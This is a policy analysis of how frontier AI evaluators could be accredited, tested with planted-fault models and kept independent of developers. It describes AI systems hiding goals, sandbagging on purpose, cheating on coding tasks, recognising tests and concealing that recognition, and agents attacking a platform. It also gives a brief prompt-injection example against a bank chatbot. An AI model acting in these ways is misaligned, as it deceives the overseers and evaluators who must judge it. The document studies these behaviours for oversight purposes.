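California nearly created a new oversight body. According to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. If one of these organizations certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

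An amendment in January 2026 replaced this with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the Senate floor analysis of that version, the commission would have designated IVOs, which could then certify and decertify models. The June version of the bill set out the commission's membership in detail and expanded its role. The commission would write two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for developers that wanted to show they went well beyond it.

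The seven seats were for a large AI business, a small AI business, an academic, civil society, workers, the president of the Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General. Only the academic had to have experience in AI safety research.

The California Chamber of Commerce criticised the plan, arguing that AI is used in health care, finance, transport and many other fields, and that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards and audit methods in all of them. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

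The objection is right about seven people working alone, but regulators usually have staff. The PCAOB's five board members rely on hundreds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested either adding staff or having working groups draft standards for the commission to approve. The objection is also weaker against a body that oversees only frontier evaluators. Such a body would need good people in perhaps four or five specialities, and would not need to know how a hospital or a bank uses AI. The thousands of specialists the Chamber prefers have also not yet agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability.

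The Chamber had also opposed AB 1405 in 2025, partly because AI auditing lacked common standards and a framework for auditors' conduct. The commission was meant to supply the standards. The Chamber may reasonably have disliked this particular proposal, but if both of its objections had prevailed, California would have had no rules for auditors and no body to write them.

On 13 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) recorded that SB 813 should pass with an amendment "to remove contingency language", meaning the clause that made the bill depend on AB 1405. The bill still included the commission at that point. By the final votes on 30 August, it no longer included the commission or the two sets of standards, and the Government Operations Agency had taken over what was left. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the Assembly vote as 67 to 6. The bill's published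 digests show these changes but do not explain them. Cost and the Chamber's opposition are both plausible reasons.

Some summaries of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site, said on a page it marked as verified on 15 September 2026 that the bill establishes the commission, but the enacted text lower on the same page contains no such body. Anyone planning to apply to the commission or cite it as a precedent can check section 8898.1 of the Government Code, which gives every task to "the agency".

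### From an audit oversight board to a clearinghouse

Academics suggested a PCAOB for AI before frontier models became the main concern. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) studied outside audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and proposed an audit oversight board for AI. It warned that audits were unlikely to hold developers to account unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, later drew a similar idea from public comments. Its *Financial Assurance* lists boards that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

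*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (28 September 2026), proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse. It would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, help finance new ones, and decide which auditor does each audit. Fees that AI companies opt in to paying would fund it.

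Under this plan, a developer that wanted an audit would apply to the clearinghouse and accept whichever accredited auditor it assigned, so the developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. Other industries offer some evidence on whether assignment and pooled payment make auditors tougher.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the work partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. That is a fair worry after the White House's treatment of CAISI in 2026. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, with direct government oversight, so an administration that could pressure an agency's testers could presumably pressure the clearinghouse too. The clearinghouse might even be easier to use against auditors, because it would control both their accreditation and their supply of work. A firm that published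 an unwelcome finding might keep its accreditation but never receive another assignment. Publishing the assignment rules and a log of every decision would make such retaliation much harder to hide.

The small number of auditors would also limit the clearinghouse's choice. If three of 12 accredited auditors could do biological testing, and one of those three had recently advised the developer, the clearinghouse would be choosing between two, and everyone involved could guess the outcome. Assignment would work better for compliance audits, which more firms can do.

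The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. Suppose the clearinghouse needs $12 million a year and all six companies that signed the White House pledge join, at $2 million each. If two leave, the others must pay $3 million each. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave first, and any large contributor could influence the rules by threatening to leave. The PCAOB avoids this problem because listed companies have to pay its levy.

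Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit, rather than a government body, run a shared fund and define who qualifies as an assessor. The criteria would start with a record in red-teaming and good internal security. The fund would in effect be an accreditor, and its decisions would matter because it paid the assessors. It could probably start sooner than a federal clearinghouse, but a developer could ignore it altogether.

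### CREST's scheme for AI security testers

CREST, a private non-profit whose members are cybersecurity companies, opened an accreditation in 2026 for firms that test the security of generative AI. Its exams for penetration testers appeared to leak in 2020.

CREST sets the criteria and decides who meets them. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the standard of evidence behind its conclusions. The firm's tests must cover everything around a model that an attacker might use, including its data sources, memory and the other software it can operate. For example, an accredited firm might test a bank's chatbot by planting an instruction in a document it reads, to see whether the chatbot will reveal another customer's balance.

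That is real safeguard testing, and frontier evaluators could borrow the method. But it is very different from testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The announcement does not mention dangerous capabilities. A firm with the badge has shown that it can test a product built on a model, but that is weak evidence that it can test the model itself for catastrophic risk.

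CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said that members had asked for the scheme because their clients wanted more information about their AI testing credentials. This demand is one reason the scheme appeared quickly. But the companies that asked for the badge are CREST's own members and will use it to win business, and no public authority can overrule CREST if it sets the standard too low. A developer should ask how many applicants have failed and whether CREST reruns any of the applicants' work.

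The entry requirement would exclude some good candidates. Applicants must hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. That is sensible for a security company, but a ten-person non-profit that only attacks language models would have to qualify for work it doesn't do.

### Cost, staff and time to a first decision

Past examples give a rough idea of what each route would take, although none of them oversaw frontier evaluators.

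| | New agency | Office in an existing agency | Private scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PCAOB | California's Government Operations Agency | CREST |
| Cost | About $68 million budgeted for 2003, its first year of operation | $5–10 million a year, the agency's 2025 estimate for an early version of AB 1405 | No public figure; lower if the body already accredits similar firms |
| Staff | Needs its own experts, lawyers, managers and IT | Can share lawyers and IT, but must find AI experts | Can draw assessors from member firms, with obvious conflicts |
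| Time | 15 months from the law to the deadline for US firms to register; almost three years to the first disciplinary orders | 16 months from signing to the criteria under SB 813; almost 28 months to the registry under AB 1405 | Two AI accreditations launched in 2026, one of them in July |

The PCAOB's budget is a poor guide to the cost of a small AI body. If each evaluator took 40 days a year to oversee, as in the safety institute example, 20 evaluators would require about four full-time assessors. Employing six would be wiser, two each for cyber, biology and compliance, so that one can take over when the other has a conflict of interest. Another eight people for investigations, standards, legal work and administration would bring the total to 14. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.2 million a year, before spending on computing and secure premises. This is only an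 illustration, but it suggests that a small inspectorate need not cost more than the registry California has planned.

Funding the new body through evaluators' fees would be difficult. If only 20 frontier evaluators shared an annual cost of $5 million, each would owe $250,000, not far below the lower end of what Brundage and colleagues think a basic audit would cost. AB 1405 covers AI auditors of every kind, so California may be able to spread the cost more widely. With 500 registered firms, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. A levy on developers would work even for a small national body. If six companies split $5 million, each would pay about $830,000, less than 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which Illinois's audit duty begins.

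A new oversight body would be hard to set up quickly. If Congress created an AI version of the PCAOB in March 2027 and it moved as fast as the original, evaluators would have to register by June 2028, and the first disciplinary order would come around January 2030. Illinois's first audits begin in January 2028, before either date. An office inside an existing agency can skip the months spent finding premises and setting up payroll, but California has allowed more than two years to build a registry that involves almost no checking. Most of the delay in any public scheme comes from writing rules, consulting on them and hiring people who can apply them.

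A private scheme could plausibly make its first decisions within a year, particularly if an organisation that already accredits testers ran it. California's registry offers a simple way to publicise those decisions, because auditors must list their accreditations when they register. If a private body had accredited an evaluator by 2029 after inspecting its finished work, customers could see that on the state's website, alongside competitors that had registered without accreditation.

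## Checking evaluators' technical competence as methods change

Whether the accreditor is UKAS, AISI or a new inspectorate, two laboratories can send it equally impressive procedures and staff lists even though one would miss a dangerous ability that the other would find. To tell them apart, the accreditor can check staff credentials, review documents, repeat a past evaluation, or set a proficiency test on models with deliberately planted faults. The test gives the most direct evidence of skill, but planted faults are hard to design well, and an evaluator that finds them may still miss a fault that arose by accident.

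### Credentials, documents and repeat evaluations

Credentials are easy to check, but few are good evidence of competence yet. In September 2025 the UK government reported that it was difficult to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance (the wider trade of checking AI systems), and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their auditors in-house because practical courses are scarce and expensive. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade body techUK, reports that the consortium due to write the government's skills framework launched only in June 2026. An exam based on that framework is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

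A staff list can still reveal gaps. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports on Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's role for role. That is too much to ask of a ten-person evaluator that does one narrow kind of test, but an assessor could instead match the team's expertise to the scope of accreditation by asking who has personally done each task it lists.

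Document review catches missing procedures and unvalidated tasks, but it is much worse at catching mistakes in the software that produced the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own audits of safety benchmarks and found five kinds of software failure that could create a conclusion without leaving any sign in the reported numbers. They then applied a six-point check to their results for two models on five benchmarks, and none of the results was solid enough to count as confirmation. The case study is small, but any evaluator could make these kinds of errors. To find them, an assessor would have to read the code and a sample of the raw outputs as well as the report.

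Changes to an evaluator's tools can also make its results misleading. Suppose a red team breaks a model's safeguards 30 times in March and 12 times in September. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that such a fall may mean that the model improved, that somebody changed the automated detector, or that the attack generator had gone out of date. The assessor could run the March and September versions of the detector on the same transcripts. If many of the results differ, the comparison between the two months is unreliable.

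Repeating a past evaluation works well for a fixed set of tasks, because the assessor can calculate how far two scores might differ by chance. It can't reveal a mistake that both runs share, such as a grading model that accepts wrong answers. It also works badly for open-ended investigations. In one set-up in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), an AI agent investigated the same faulty model 16 times with the same tools and found the fault eight times. An accreditor who repeated an investigation like that once would get a different answer half the time, even though the investigator's skill had not changed.

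### Trials on models with planted faults

In ordinary laboratory work, the organiser of a proficiency test might add a known amount of lead to a water sample and see whether each laboratory measures it correctly. A draft policy from UKAS (2026) would require laboratories to take part in such tests wherever suitable ones exist. An applicant would have to perform satisfactorily, or correct the cause of its poor results, before gaining accreditation. Where no suitable test exists, the laboratory could show that its results are valid by other means, such as repeating its own measurements. A laboratory that evaluates AI could therefore gain accreditation without being tested on whether it can find a planted fault. However, the draft lets UKAS require a particular test where it considers this necessary to demonstrate competence.

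The equivalent of the spiked water sample is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. They call it a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained one to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated judge that rates a model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report.

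Three out of four is encouraging but imprecise. The Wilson interval runs from about 30% to 95%, so the true success rate could be well below half. Success also depended on tools. Anthropic later set AI agents the same challenge, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning. An evaluator without such access could fail the test and still be competent at its normal work. A proficiency test should therefore provide exactly the access named in the evaluator's scope.

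Human teams can't take the same test again once they know the answer, which is one reason for using agents. A single agent solved Anthropic's challenge 13% of the time, and a group of agents that pooled their findings solved it 42% of the time. Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing the agents, so these figures may overstate their ability. An accreditor could run an agent on each new test model to see how hard the fault is to find. If a freely available agent finds the fault every time, the accreditor would learn little about an evaluator who also finds it. The accreditor would need to keep the agent's instructions constant, because *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives.

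AuditBench offers a much larger set of test models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models a total of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which the models mostly deny when asked. Their investigating agent, allowed ten guesses about each model, succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best additional tool.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. An accreditor that tested applicants only on the easier type of model would overestimate their competence.

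*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest in which investigators had to identify which of five models were underperforming on purpose. Two were, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that could arouse suspicion. In 160 person-hours, the investigators caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin.

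A pass mark of four out of five would have failed that team, which represented some of the most experienced organisations in the field. It would be unreasonable to require this test for accreditation today, but until somebody can pass it, accreditors could reasonably forbid accredited evaluators to state that a model is not sandbagging.

The contest also suggests an easier test for capability laboratories. Both underperforming models recovered their full performance when the investigators trained them on a single correct answer from the relevant evaluation. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. But a laboratory that measures hacking ability doesn't need to know whether a model was holding back, as long as it gets the model's full score. An accreditor could give the laboratory a model whose true score the accreditor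 already knows and check how close the laboratory's result comes.

### How many planted faults to use

Suppose a proficiency test contains five faults and an evaluator must find at least four. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of finding each one, there are 32 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. Six of them pass: the five with a single miss and the one with none. The evaluator therefore passes 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time. In general, with n faults, a pass mark of m and a probability p of finding each fault, the chance of passing is:

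P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of n.

| Chance of finding each fault | Passes if 4 of 5 required | Passes if 8 of 10 required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% |

Doubling the number of faults keeps out most of the poor evaluators without making good ones less likely to pass. It is less effective against the mediocre evaluator in the middle row, who still passes more than a third of the time. Retakes undo much of the benefit. With three attempts on fresh models, the evaluator in the top row would pass the five-fault test at least once 46% of the time, and the ten-fault test 16% of the time. An accreditor should limit the number of attempts or count all of them.

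An evaluator could pass these tests by calling every model faulty. Including clean models, as Taylor and colleagues did, prevents this. Suppose the test has five faulty and five clean models, and an evaluator passes if it identifies at least four of the faulty ones and wrongly accuses no more than one of the clean ones. Somebody who tossed a coin for each model would pass 3.5% of the time. An evaluator with a 90% chance of judging each model correctly would pass 84% of the time, so about one in six evaluators this good would fail. Refusing accreditation on that result alone would be hard to justify, and allowing a second attempt would be fairer.

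The calculation also assumes that finding one fault does not make finding the next more likely. If the organiser planted all five in the same way, one tool might reveal all of them or none, and an evaluator with a 50% chance of having the right tool would pass half the time. The pass rate depends just as much on the choice of models. An evaluator with the AuditBench agent's average success rate on the easier models would pass the five-fault test about 20% of the time, but 1% of the time with the agent's rate on the hardest models.

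Some faults are harder to detect than others. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested an AI auditor on medical models with planted flaws and a sealed answer key. In all three runs, the auditor found a reversed effect that greatly changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but missed another that affected 18% of patients, where the average change in log-odds was about a seventh as large. A fixed script found both. An accreditor that only counts faults would treat these two as equal, so it should decide beforehand which faults a competent evaluator must find.

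At the pace of the first phase of the sandbagging contest, a ten-model test would take 320 person-hours, or four people working for two weeks. A large evaluator could probably manage that once a year, but it would be hard for a ten-person non-profit with an audit due. The organiser would also need new models each time. Evaluators can practise on the models in AuditBench, but an exam can't use them because the models and their training data are public.

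### Planted faults and natural ones

A fault that researchers insert quickly may look different inside a model from one that emerges over months of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject often leaves marks in its internal activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. By comparing the model before and after this training, an AI agent could reliably work out what the training was for. An evaluator of a real frontier model often has no earlier version to compare against that differs only in lacking the fault.

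*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the planting method matters. The researchers trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, one of which was to bring up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The results of four techniques for examining a model's internals still varied widely with the training method, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the originals. One technique identified the quirk 41% of the time in the originals and 16% in the imitators.

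These experiments used small models and trivial quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to a frontier model. They suggest that planted faults are often too easy to find, but planted faults can also be too hard. Taylor and colleagues note that their underperforming models, which a team had deliberately trained to deceive evaluators, may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident. A real model that reasons about its strategy in writing might reveal that it is underperforming.

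We therefore can't convert a score of 80% on planted faults into an 80% chance of finding natural ones. Nobody knows how many natural faults a real model has, so if an evaluator reports three, there might have been three to find or thirty. Participants in a trial also know that it probably contains planted faults, whereas an evaluator on its fifteenth routine job may stop looking sooner.

Building the altered models better would help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks on whether an altered model looks natural. For example, a classifier that tries to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's should be right only half the time. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods, including imitation, in every set of altered models. With such a set, a poor result would be good evidence that an evaluator was not ready, especially if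 it missed faults that most other evaluators found. A good result would show that the evaluator could handle known types of fault, and the accreditor should describe it that way.

### Who can serve as assessor

Building these tests and judging the results requires experts, who are hard to find. Anthropic describes recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful trials as "near-impossible", even though it has more money and contacts than any accreditor. techUK reports a shortage across AI assurance of people with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical skills.

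Suppose 20 people in a country can judge a test of biological capability. Ten work for developers, six for evaluators and four for a government institute. The accreditor excludes the developers' staff because their employers are the evaluators' customers. If the applicant employs three of the remaining ten and another two recently left it, five are eligible. Only two of those might be free when the assessment is due, and both might work for the applicant's competitors.

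The accreditor can make better use of scarce specialists by dividing up the assessment. A statistician from any field can check the uncertainty calculation, and a good software engineer can look for the errors that Li and colleagues describe. Neither needs to have worked in frontier AI. The specialists can then concentrate on whether the tasks represent the danger and whether the staff got the model's best performance. Proficiency tests save even more of the specialists' time, because one expert can design a good set of models for testing every evaluator in that field. Developers' staff could suggest realistic faults for the organiser to plant without learning which ones it used or who was taking the test.

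| | Hiring | Peer assessors | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | Can contract specialists by the day, but has few AI testers of its own | Already brings in outside technical assessors | Would probably need a ministry to sponsor clearance for its AI assessors |
| AI safety institute | Already employs testers, though each day they spend on vetting is a day away from testing | Could borrow them from evaluators, who would be judging competitors beside a larger competitor | Easiest for its own staff; slower for outsiders |
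| Purpose-built body | Could set its pay and recruit for a few specialities, but starts with nobody | Could require every accredited evaluator to lend staff for a few days a year | Simple for a public office; a private body would need a government sponsor |

The institute has a clear advantage at first, but that advantage is less certain over several years because assessors' knowledge goes out of date as methods change. UKAS is not allowed to do the testing it accredits, so a specialist who joined its permanent staff would gradually lose touch with the work. A purpose-built body would have the same problem if it never ran evaluations. Both could use part-time assessors who still test models for a living, and require each one to have tested a model within the past year.

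Lending staff would keep assessors up to date, but American auditing before the PCAOB shows the risk of relying on peers alone. A permanent employee of the accreditor should lead each assessment and choose the peers, and whoever makes the final decision should have access to the proficiency test results. The international standard for accreditors already treats reviewing such results as an assessment technique (ILAC, 2024).

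### How fast standards and methods age

AISI tested 30 models in 2023–25, or about 15 a year. Developers released others that it did not test, so this understates how quickly new models arrive. Compared with that rate, the normal steps in accreditation look slow.

| Step | Time | Models AISI would test meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a test to a medical laboratory's scope at UKAS | About 3 months (2019 guidance) | 4 |
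| Interval between UKAS's regular visits | About a year | 15 |
| Publication of ISO/IEC 42001 to the first UKAS accreditation | 25 months | 31 |
| Switching inspection bodies to the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 | 3 years | 45 |
| UKAS's full reassessment cycle | 4 years | 60 |
| Previous edition of ISO/IEC 17020 to the current one | 14 years | 210 |

The last row is less of a concern than it may seem, because a general standard such as ISO/IEC 17025 leaves the choice of methods to the laboratory and so can stay the same for a decade. The methods named in the scope of accreditation and the models in the proficiency test need to change quickly. If a committee wrote a particular set of tasks into an international standard, laboratories might have to keep running them long after every model could solve them.

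Evaluation methods stop working when models can solve nearly all the tasks, because the score no longer separates a capable model from a very capable one. They also stop working when tasks leak into training data, because a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

Models can also recognise a test. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator could therefore validate a method that searches the reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", find nothing with it a year later, and wrongly conclude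 that models no longer recognise tests.

More realistic tests are a partial answer to models recognising that they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real uses of a model. The average score on their measure of how closely audit conversations resembled real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though the audits were still far from passing for real use. The rate at which models cheated on their coding tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that recognising the test made little difference in that case.

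Chiodo would instead sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't help to anticipate new problems. He said of models that no longer show when they recognise a test, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." An accreditor can't solve it either, but it can require evaluators to report how they checked for recognition and when they last confirmed that the check worked.

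### Flexible scopes and short approvals

Most accredited medical laboratories have a fixed scope and must usually apply before they add or change a test, according to UKAS's *Guidance for ISO 15189 2022 accredited medical laboratories* (2026). UKAS guidance last revised in 2019 gave three months as the normal lead time for assessing such a change. A frontier evaluator that had to wait that long might get approval for a set of tasks just as the tasks were becoming too easy for models.

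Under a flexible scope, a laboratory can change its methods within agreed limits and claim accreditation for the new ones immediately. UKAS encourages this for laboratories that do many genetic tests, because those tests change often. UKAS also has guidance on flexible scopes for inspection bodies, so compliance auditors could use them too. The imaginary hacking laboratory could replace its tasks, tools or grading model under such a scope, but would still have to apply before testing for biological capability.

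Customers may rely on a new method before anyone checks it. Swedac, Sweden's national accreditor, explains in *Accreditation with flexible scope* that it reviews changes retrospectively and that its website may not show a laboratory's current methods. When UKAS tried a looser arrangement with some genetics laboratories, not all of them could produce records showing that they had validated their methods, taken proficiency tests and trained their staff. Young AI evaluators would probably do worse, because these were established laboratories in a field with a long tradition of quality control.

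An evaluator should therefore have to earn flexibility, perhaps after a year of clean records under a fixed scope. The evaluator could send the accreditor its validation study on the day it first used a new method, and mark the resulting reports "method not yet assessed". The accreditor would then have, say, 30 days to object.

Shorter accreditation periods are a blunter way to keep assessments current. If accreditation lapsed after 12 months, no evaluator could rely for four years on an assessment of methods it had abandoned. Fully reassessing a dozen evaluators every year, at about 36 assessor-days each, would take 432 assessor-days a year, or roughly two full-time assessors, compared with 108 on a four-year cycle. That is manageable, but the same few specialists would have to do most of the work, and as they tired they might simply repeat earlier approvals. If the accreditor fell behind,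 an evaluator could also lose its status halfway through an audit. Automatic extensions of a month or two, each published by the accreditor, would prevent that.

Reassessment could instead follow events. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold, with fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An accreditor could treat its own approvals in the same way. For the hacking laboratory, sensible triggers would include:

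- anything that requires fresh validation under its scope, such as a new grading model
- the departure of the person who approves the tasks
- a failed proficiency test
- a large, unexplained difference from another evaluator's score on the same model
- a leak of the tasks

An evaluator has a reason to keep quiet about an event that would trigger a reassessment, so the accreditor may be the last to hear of it, as UKAS was with Kingspan's fire tests. At least some triggers should therefore be events the accreditor can observe itself, such as a model's release or a proficiency test result. Triggers can also be too sensitive. An evaluator that faced a reassessment whenever its score differed from a rival's might avoid comparing scores at all.

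Criteria based on outcomes would need revising least often. The accreditor could require the laboratory to estimate a test model's known ability to within five percentage points, by any method, instead of prescribing 600 tasks and a particular interval. The laboratory could then change its tools every week. But it would also have an incentive to become good at evaluating the accreditor's test models and neglect everything else, so the organiser would have to keep varying them.

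An accreditor could also measure outcomes by recording serious faults that came to light after an evaluation and asking whether a competent evaluator with the same access would have found them. Such cases would be rare and might take years to accumulate. The record would also cover only missed faults, so an evaluator could protect it by raising an alarm about every model. False alarms are much harder to count in real models, where a fault that nobody has confirmed may still exist. The accreditor would have to count them in proficiency tests, using models it knew had no serious faults.

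## Keeping evaluators and their accreditor independent of AI companies

An evaluator that can find a fault may still play it down if the developer pays for the test and decides who does the next one. The accreditor's job is to prevent this, but it needs funding too, and that can compromise its own independence. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. An evaluator independent of developers might still be badly supervised because its accreditor can't afford to lose its fees, and a well-protected accreditor might oversee evaluators whose staff all hope for jobs at the companies they test. The evidence on evaluators' independence is much better than the evidence on accreditors', thanks to an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

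### How a developer can influence an evaluator

A developer has at least six ways to put pressure on an evaluator:

- Fees: it can stop paying, or offer other work that is worth more to the evaluator than the audit.
- Choice of evaluator: it can hire whoever it expects to be most generous, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping" in its June framework.
- Access: it can give less of it next time to a team that embarrassed it.
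- Equity: shares in the developer give an evaluator's staff a reason to hope for good results. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that people who join evaluators from AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time.
- Staff movement: a tester who wants a job at the developer may avoid annoying its managers.
- Publication rights: if the developer can block or edit the report, it doesn't need to influence the findings.

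Evaluator shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators test the same model in good faith and get scores of 33%, 36%, 38%, 41% and 44%, because their tasks and elicitation skill differ. The developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if the score reaches 40%. If it has noticed which evaluator usually scores lowest, it can hire that one every year and stay under the threshold. An accreditor that inspected only that evaluator might find nothing wrong.

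Friendships can also compromise independence, and they are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied. Recusal seems right for staff who have lived with or dated people at the developer, and an evaluator can keep a register of such ties. But excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would leave few experts in a field this small.

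### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in their sample to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

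The new system changed several things at once. It assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants pick them, and it paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

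Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have solved the problem.

### What carries over to AI

The study is good evidence that auditors' incentives can change both what they report and what companies do. However, it tested random assignment, payment from a central pool and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that adopted only the pooled payment could not expect the same result.

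Repeat checks would be easier in AI in one respect, because a model checkpoint stays the same and an accreditor can rerun the same tasks on it. A factory's emissions vary from hour to hour, so an honest auditor and an honest inspector may get different readings. Access would be harder in AI, because an accreditor would need the developer's permission or a legal right to use an unreleased model, whereas Gujarat's regulator could send engineers to a plant.

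Pollution is also measured in standard units against a legal limit. A rechecker can show that a reading of 140 should have been 200, but two risk reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a safety argument is good enough. Paying evaluators to agree with a second reviewer would therefore reward conformity. Accuracy bonuses would suit capability tests on models whose true score the accreditor knows, but they would be a mistake for risk reviews.

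An accreditor would also have far fewer companies to compare. Duflo and colleagues had data from hundreds of plants, so they could see readings piling up just under the limit. If six AI developers each published two reports a year, an accreditor would have only 12 reports, and a few scores of 38% or 39% would prove nothing. It would have to find distortion by reading the files behind each report.

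No one has run a comparable experiment for frontier AI, and developers' reports are probably not as dishonest as the Gujarat audits were. Evaluators such as METR publish their methods and care about their reputations. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when a firm audits in private and its main readers are the client and its lawyers.

### What developers agreed to in 2026

Evaluators won better publication terms in 2026, but developers still control evaluators' access to models. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test.

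METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. That is about what a basic audit might cost. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are less of a temptation than cash, but an evaluator that can't finish an inquiry without them still depends on the developer. METR also depended on OpenAI for its analysis, which used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An accreditor could require evaluators to disclose donated computing as if it were income, and to repeat a sample of their analysis with another company's model.

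Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

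In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR took no payment for this work but received free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

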